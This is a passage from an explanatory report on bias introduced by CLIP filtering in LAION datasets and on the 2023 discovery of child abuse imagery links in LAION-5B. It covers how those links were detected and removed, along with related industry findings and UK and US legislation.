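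The auditors also made up these captions, whereas the filter can only keep text from web pages. They wrote that they wanted to show how easily they could produce such cases. That ease makes it plausible that the filter lets through many offensive captions, but only comparing what it keeps with what it rejects can show whether it favours them.

### LAION's reply

Schuhmann and colleagues conceded much of this in their 2022 paper on LAION-5B. By curating with CLIP, they wrote, "we also incur its flaws and model biases". They added that outsiders could not easily assess those biases, because OpenAI's training data was private, and that filtering by cosine similarity might make the biases worse. They defended the filter on the grounds that people could not have checked a collection of this size by hand.

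The LAION team said that the audit and similar work had led them to improve the tags for inappropriate content in LAION-5B. They also added a watermark filter and asked users to report further problems. Their main argument was that most companies and institutions crawl the web in much the same way but keep the results private, so an open dataset gives the public its first look at what such models learn from.

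The auditors partly agreed. They commended LAION's effort "in one sense", because it let researchers and regulators study a kind of dataset that normally stays inside large technology companies. But they objected to the terms of release. LAION had put LAION-400M under a permissive licence and left users to deal with copyright and requests for removal. Birhane and colleagues thought a non-commercial, research-only licence might be justified. LAION's later advice to use LAION-5B only for academic research went some way towards this, but it was not a licence condition.

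The auditors also doubted that data could be cleaned as fast as it was collected. LAION had estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion pairs. The makers of ImageNet, which had fewer than 15 million images, had taken about ten years to deal with its offensive categories, and other researchers kept using the uncorrected version.

### What the filter removed from DataComp

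Nobody could test the filter directly on LAION's data, because LAION had not saved the pairs it rejected. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering image-text data, provided a close substitute in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl that had not yet been through a CLIP filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) filtered a sample of 12.8 million of these pairs with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at a threshold of 0.243, which keeps the top 30%. It then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that survived.

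The filter kept English text much more often than text in other languages, as one would expect of a model trained for English. In a sample of 100,000 texts, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed, compared with 30% of the whole sample. That means about 20% of the other texts passed, and filtering raised the English share from 36% to 57%. The effect on LAION-5B was probably smaller, since LAION scored other languages with a multilingual model and a lower threshold. The filter also favoured websites from Western countries. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, that gap shrank but did not always disappear.

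To study gender, Hong and colleagues ran 100,000 images through Amazon's Rekognition software and used the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but the filter widened a gap that already existed, which they call exclusion amplification. Female faces were more numerous and passed more often among people under 20, while the reverse was true above that age.

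Hong and colleagues sorted the faces by race by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of reference photographs of people who had stated their own race. About two-thirds of the faces fell into the White group before filtering, but Black and Latino faces passed the filter at higher rates than White faces. Asian faces had the lowest pass rate.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than those with other identity words. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, possibly because their business depends on describing pictures accurately. Hong and colleagues point out that the filter therefore favours images that their owners sell.

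One of Hong and colleagues' smaller results bears directly on the 2021 audit. They found 211 sexually explicit texts from websites that a commercial service had classed as unsafe for work. Only 11 of them (5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with an average of 30%, so the filter removed explicit text at a higher rate than other text. Hong and colleagues stress that it didn't remove everything, and they estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit texts would get through at the scale of CommonPool. The sample is small, and DataComp's makers had already run a separate filter for sexual content, so the remaining texts may be unusual.

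Hong and colleagues caution that their group labels are imperfect. Rekognition guesses gender from a face and allows only two answers. Such software also makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Words are poor proxies too. "Black" and "white" mostly described clothes, so they dropped both from the analysis. The pass rates also don't show that CLIP rejects a picture because it shows a woman. Pictures of men may come more often from websites with careful alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of them. Hong and colleagues left the causal question to later work, but argue that the resulting dataset is less representative whatever the cause.

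### Hateful text in the larger dataset

A comparison of two LAION datasets gives another hint about the filter. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They scored each caption with pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probabilities that a text is hateful, targeted at a person or group, or aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three exceeded 0.5.

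In LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions failed, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B. The rate rose by about 15%, or by at least 12% after allowing for sampling error, which means the larger dataset had about 460 more such captions per million. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it depends on one classifier, pysentimiento. As far as the auditors knew, nobody had tested its reliability across varieties of English. In one of their examples, it rated a political headline about taxes and "illegal immigrants" 90% likely to be hateful.

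The paper presents the increase as a result of scale, but it compares only two datasets, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of their other differences. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, or that lowering the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 let in more hateful text. If the lower threshold is the reason, hateful captions tend to have low CLIP scores, and a stricter CLIP filter would remove more of them. The astronaut example suggests the opposite. Comparing LAION-2B pairs that score between 0.28 and 0.3 with those that score above 0.3 would help show whether the threshold is the reason.

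The same study confirmed that image tags are a poor way to filter out harmful text. Among images with an NSFW score of at least 0.5, about 6% had captions that were probably hateful. The figure was 0.24% for images scoring below 0.5, but these make up most of the dataset. The auditors recommended filtering images and text together. They also repeated their support for open datasets, without which they could not have done the audit.

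### How far the bias carries into trained models

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured who appears in the filtered data. It used software to label almost 200 million human figures by perceived gender and race in a copy of the dataset with 91% of the original pairs. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. It labelled 28% as White, about four times as many as the next largest group, and could not assign a race to more than half.

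*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined 79,902 faces from the revised Re-LAION-5B. One classifier put the male share at 57% to 61%, and another at over 70%. This gap exceeds the three-point shift Hong and colleagues measured, but Hong and colleagues used the same software before and after filtering, so some of its errors should cancel out. In both classifiers' results, White people and adults aged 20 to 39 were overrepresented, and women were concentrated in the younger age groups and men in the older ones.

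Girrbach and colleagues also looked at captions containing any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "suspect". Compared with their share of the whole dataset, men appeared 57% more often with these captions, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. People perceived as White appeared 22% less often.

They then tested whether such patterns reappear in models. For each of some 2,600 words for occupations, social roles and traits, they took the LAION-400M captions that contain the word and calculated how many of the matching images show women, out of those that show only women or only men. This is the bias of the data. For a CLIP model, they measured the bias of a word c as

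d(c) = [ average of cos(x, c) over images x of women − average of cos(y, c) over images y of men ] / s

where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and the word, and s is the standard deviation of those similarities over all the images. A positive d(c) means that the model associates the word more with women. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women.

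Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each model's gender bias from the bias in the data. The line explained 57% to 71% of the variation for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, depending on the test images, 64% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. The percentage refers to differences between words, such as how much more male "sailor" is than "nurse". It does not measure how much bias a model adds overall, because the line would fit just as well if the model made every occupation more male by the same amount.

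The result is good evidence that models pick up gender associations from their training data, but it is a correlation. Stable Diffusion 1 also depends on OpenAI's text encoder, whose training data probably contains many of the same stereotypes. Girrbach and colleagues could not separate the two influences because they did not retrain any model on altered data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions they needed were paired with pictures of people who are not White.

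## Abuse imagery in LAION-5B and the response to it

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studies the misuse of technology. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline the day before the report came out and released a cleaned version eight months later.

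LAION had known of the risk since at least 2021, the year of Birhane and colleagues' audit. When a researcher asked about illegal images on LAION's Discord server, lead engineer Richard Vencu replied that the team had tried to remove them, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes this reply and reports that in August 2022 someone alerted Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, to an entry whose caption seemed to concern child abuse. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B answered that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry anyway.

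The AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had noticed that report and found a suspicious caption in the dataset, tipped off Thiel. Work began in September 2023. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first sample produced no matches with known abuse images but prompted him to look for a better way to search. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and found none. That was weak evidence of its absence, because most US institutions cannot legally view such images, even to check a dataset.

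### How the study found the images

Thiel could search without looking at any pictures because child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short fingerprints computed from images that their analysts have confirmed as abuse. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. Perceptual hashes, which Microsoft's PhotoDNA service uses, still match after an image is resized or slightly edited.

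PhotoDNA handled five images per second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the entries that LAION's NSFW score rated most likely to be sexual. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images itself, so Stanford never downloaded them.

Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose analysts may lawfully view the images. They confirmed cases, threw out false matches and marked images in which they could not judge a person's age. He then ran a nearest-neighbour search from the confirmed images, using the embeddings supplied with the dataset. The human check came first partly because a false match would have led the search to irrelevant pictures.

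The nearest-neighbour search produced hundreds of thousands more images to check with PhotoDNA. Thiel ran the images that PhotoDNA did not match through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. He also compared cryptographic hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of abuse.

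The report calls the resulting count "inherently a significant undercount". About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, and he had no access to the images as LAION had originally downloaded them. Hash lists are incomplete, and the NSFW scores that guided the search are sometimes wrong. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found.

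The count also does not show how common abuse images were in the dataset. LAION later divided 1,008 by the size of the dataset and got 0.000017%, but that figure is right only if every image Thiel did not check was harmless. Dividing by the number of images he checked would overstate the rate, because he had picked the ones most likely to be illegal.

### Why embeddings and hashes both miss images

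LAION had also used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content, but the filter missed material that Thiel later found with the help of such embeddings. One difference is that the filter compared images with category words, while Thiel compared them with confirmed abuse images, which are much more specific. Thiel also thought that some of the filter's words made little sense, because they named legal concepts that an image model was unlikely to have learned.

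Most of the images he found had high NSFW scores, partly because he started his search among high-scoring images. But LAION saw the same pattern when it later matched outside hash lists against the whole dataset. LAION's detector had thus flagged most of the known images as sexual, but the separate check for minors failed, and LAION's policy was to keep images with high NSFW scores in LAION-5B.

A better embedding search could not guarantee that a dataset is free of abuse images. Images with similar subjects have similar embeddings, but whether an image is illegal may depend on a person's age, which even C3P's analysts could not always judge. No fixed distance between embeddings separates illegal images from lawful ones. Widening the search to catch illegal images that a narrow one misses would also delete many lawful images, and it would still miss illegal images unlike any confirmed case.

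Hash matching is far more precise, but it recognises only images that are already on a list. An image that analysts first identified in 2024 would not have been on any list during LAION's crawl in 2021. Classifiers such as Thorn's are meant to fill this gap by estimating whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, though they make more errors. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of this kind, including its known limitations.

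Thiel said that LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation during the crawl.

### Whether models learned from the images

C3P's checks are strong evidence that LAION-5B linked to abuse images, but they do not establish that the developers of a particular model trained it on those images, or that such training changed what the model produces. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* does not distinguish between links in the dataset and images used in training when it describes Stable Diffusion and similar models as "trained directly on CSAM".

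Whether a given model was trained on such images depends on which part of the dataset its developers used, what they filtered out, and which links still worked when they downloaded the pictures. The first version of Stable Diffusion likely was. When LAION later checked hashes supplied by Thiel, 788 matched entries in the English part of the dataset. The first training stage of Stable Diffusion 1-1 covered about a fifth of that part. A random fifth would include about 160 of the 788, or somewhat fewer given dead links. These are suspected rather than confirmed abuse images, but it would be surprising if none were illegal.

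Stability AI told 404 Media that the report dealt with LAION-5B as a whole, whereas its models were trained on "a filtered subset". It said it had then fine-tuned them to reduce remaining problems, and that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. In its statement, Stability AI did not say what the filter removed. The subsets known to have been used for version 1 were selected by language, image size, aesthetic score and watermarks, none of which would reliably exclude abuse images. This defence may apply better to later versions, and Thiel thought that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved.

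Thiel's report says that the images likely influence what a model produces, but not necessarily drastically beyond what it could produce by combining concepts it has learned separately. His methods detect images and can't measure this influence. Thiel was more concerned about repeated copies of the same picture, which reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. That concern is plausible because Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes.

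Victims are harmed however this question is settled. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of information technology, told 404 Media that survivors have dealt with the circulation of their images for years, and a dataset that leads people to download them adds to that circulation.

### LAION's withdrawal and the cleaned dataset

On 19 December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M. It said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content", pointed to the filters it had used, and stressed that it had distributed only links. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law required the immediate deletion of CSAM.

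LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication. People who find security flaws normally warn the organisation responsible first, and earlier notice could have led to an earlier withdrawal. Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which could seek the removal of the images, but anyone could still download the dataset in the meantime.

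LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. C3P supplied 14 million hashes, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the web, supplied 2.2 million, and Thiel supplied 3,114. LAION could compare them with its dataset without opening any links because in early 2023 it had computed hashes of its images to detect whether someone had swapped the picture behind a link.

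C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. After allowing for overlaps, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed links to photographs that did not show abuse but exposed private information about children, after Human Rights Watch had reported 399 suspected cases.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to CSAM known to C3P and the IWF, and says this number refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. But a count of known images can't rule out unknown ones, and LAION's hashes match only identical files. 1,400 of Thiel's hashes had no match, possibly because websites had altered the files since LAION processed them.

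LAION also subtracted the 1,008 links that Thiel had confirmed as live from the total it removed, and estimated that the remaining links, about 1,228, were dead. This method is too simple because Thiel had checked only part of the dataset and may never have reached some of those remaining links.

About 5.5 billion pairs remain in Re-LAION-5B, which comes in two versions. LAION removed a further 65 million pairs from the "research" version because they had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious text. This precaution may have removed some illegal images that were not on any hash list. LAION removed 176 million pairs from the "research-safe" version to get rid of most sexual content. Users must give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research, and LAION still advises against building products with it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption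 19M)* (2025), for example, builds on the new dataset.

### Old copies and trained models

Withdrawing LAION-5B did not delete the copies that others had made. Buschek and Thorp note that hundreds of academic projects had used it. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford report called on everyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. No central authority could make them do so.

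Cleaning a copy of the dataset was also difficult. Thiel had at first hoped to remove only the illegal links, but realised that people could use a public record of the changes to find the images. LAION therefore removed the links together with millions of unrelated ones. Anyone with an old copy can now delete every entry that is missing from Re-LAION-5B without learning which of them led to abuse images.

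This helps only with datasets derived from LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* points out that DataComp's CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Users of CommonPool would still have to check it separately.

Deleting links from the dataset does not change models already trained on the images. The Stanford report recommended retiring models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures, and said websites should stop distributing them where feasible. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of such models. He thought the models did most of the harm, but at the end of December 2023 he knew of no platform that had removed any. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but this could not affect copies people had already downloaded.

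It is also hard to say how many current models are connected to the old dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) observes that developers have become more cautious about disclosing their training data.

### Abuse images in other training sets

Later findings suggest that the problem is common in data scraped from the web. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to show abuse or other harmful material involving minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. The centre did not search for images previously unknown to it, so this count is also a minimum. The dataset had been available online since 2019, and more than 250 academic works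 had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. NudeNet is older than CLIP, so scraping can bring abuse images into a dataset even without CLIP filtering.

Amazon reported the largest numbers, sending NCMEC hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025, nearly all from outside data it had gathered for AI training, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon said it had removed the items before training its models. It also said it had deliberately made its hash matching over-inclusive, which produced many false positives, so the reports can't serve as a count of abuse images. NCMEC complained that no one could act on the reports because they contained too little information about where the images came from.

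Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had also found and reported suspected abuse material in training data. Meta and Anthropic said they scan for it. Anthropic had reported none, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. Outsiders can't check these statements the way Thiel checked LAION-5B, because the companies keep their training data private.

In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* reported on a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on child abuse images. Supporting this allegation would require evidence about xAI's training data.

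### Permission to test

Laws against possessing abuse images also restrict people who want to test AI systems for them. Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies in Britain faced serious legal risk if they tested whether a model could produce such material. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows ministers to authorise organisations to carry out such tests.

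Ministers must make regulations, and Parliament must approve them, before the permission takes effect. During the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised strict safeguards and oversight. The power concerns what models can produce, so it does not solve Thiel's problem of finding out what a training set contains. The Act separately makes it an offence to make, possess or supply image generators adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, this offence is aimed at people who adapt models for that purpose, not at AI developers in general.

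Senator Cornyn introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in the US Senate in July 2025. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for screening AI training datasets for known CSAM, and would give companies that followed them limited protection from liability. Legilist's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

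Cornyn's announcement cited nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated material. But in January 2026 the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out that 380,000 of them, or 78%, were Amazon's hash matches and involved no AI-generated images (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for images that a model had produced and for images found in training data.
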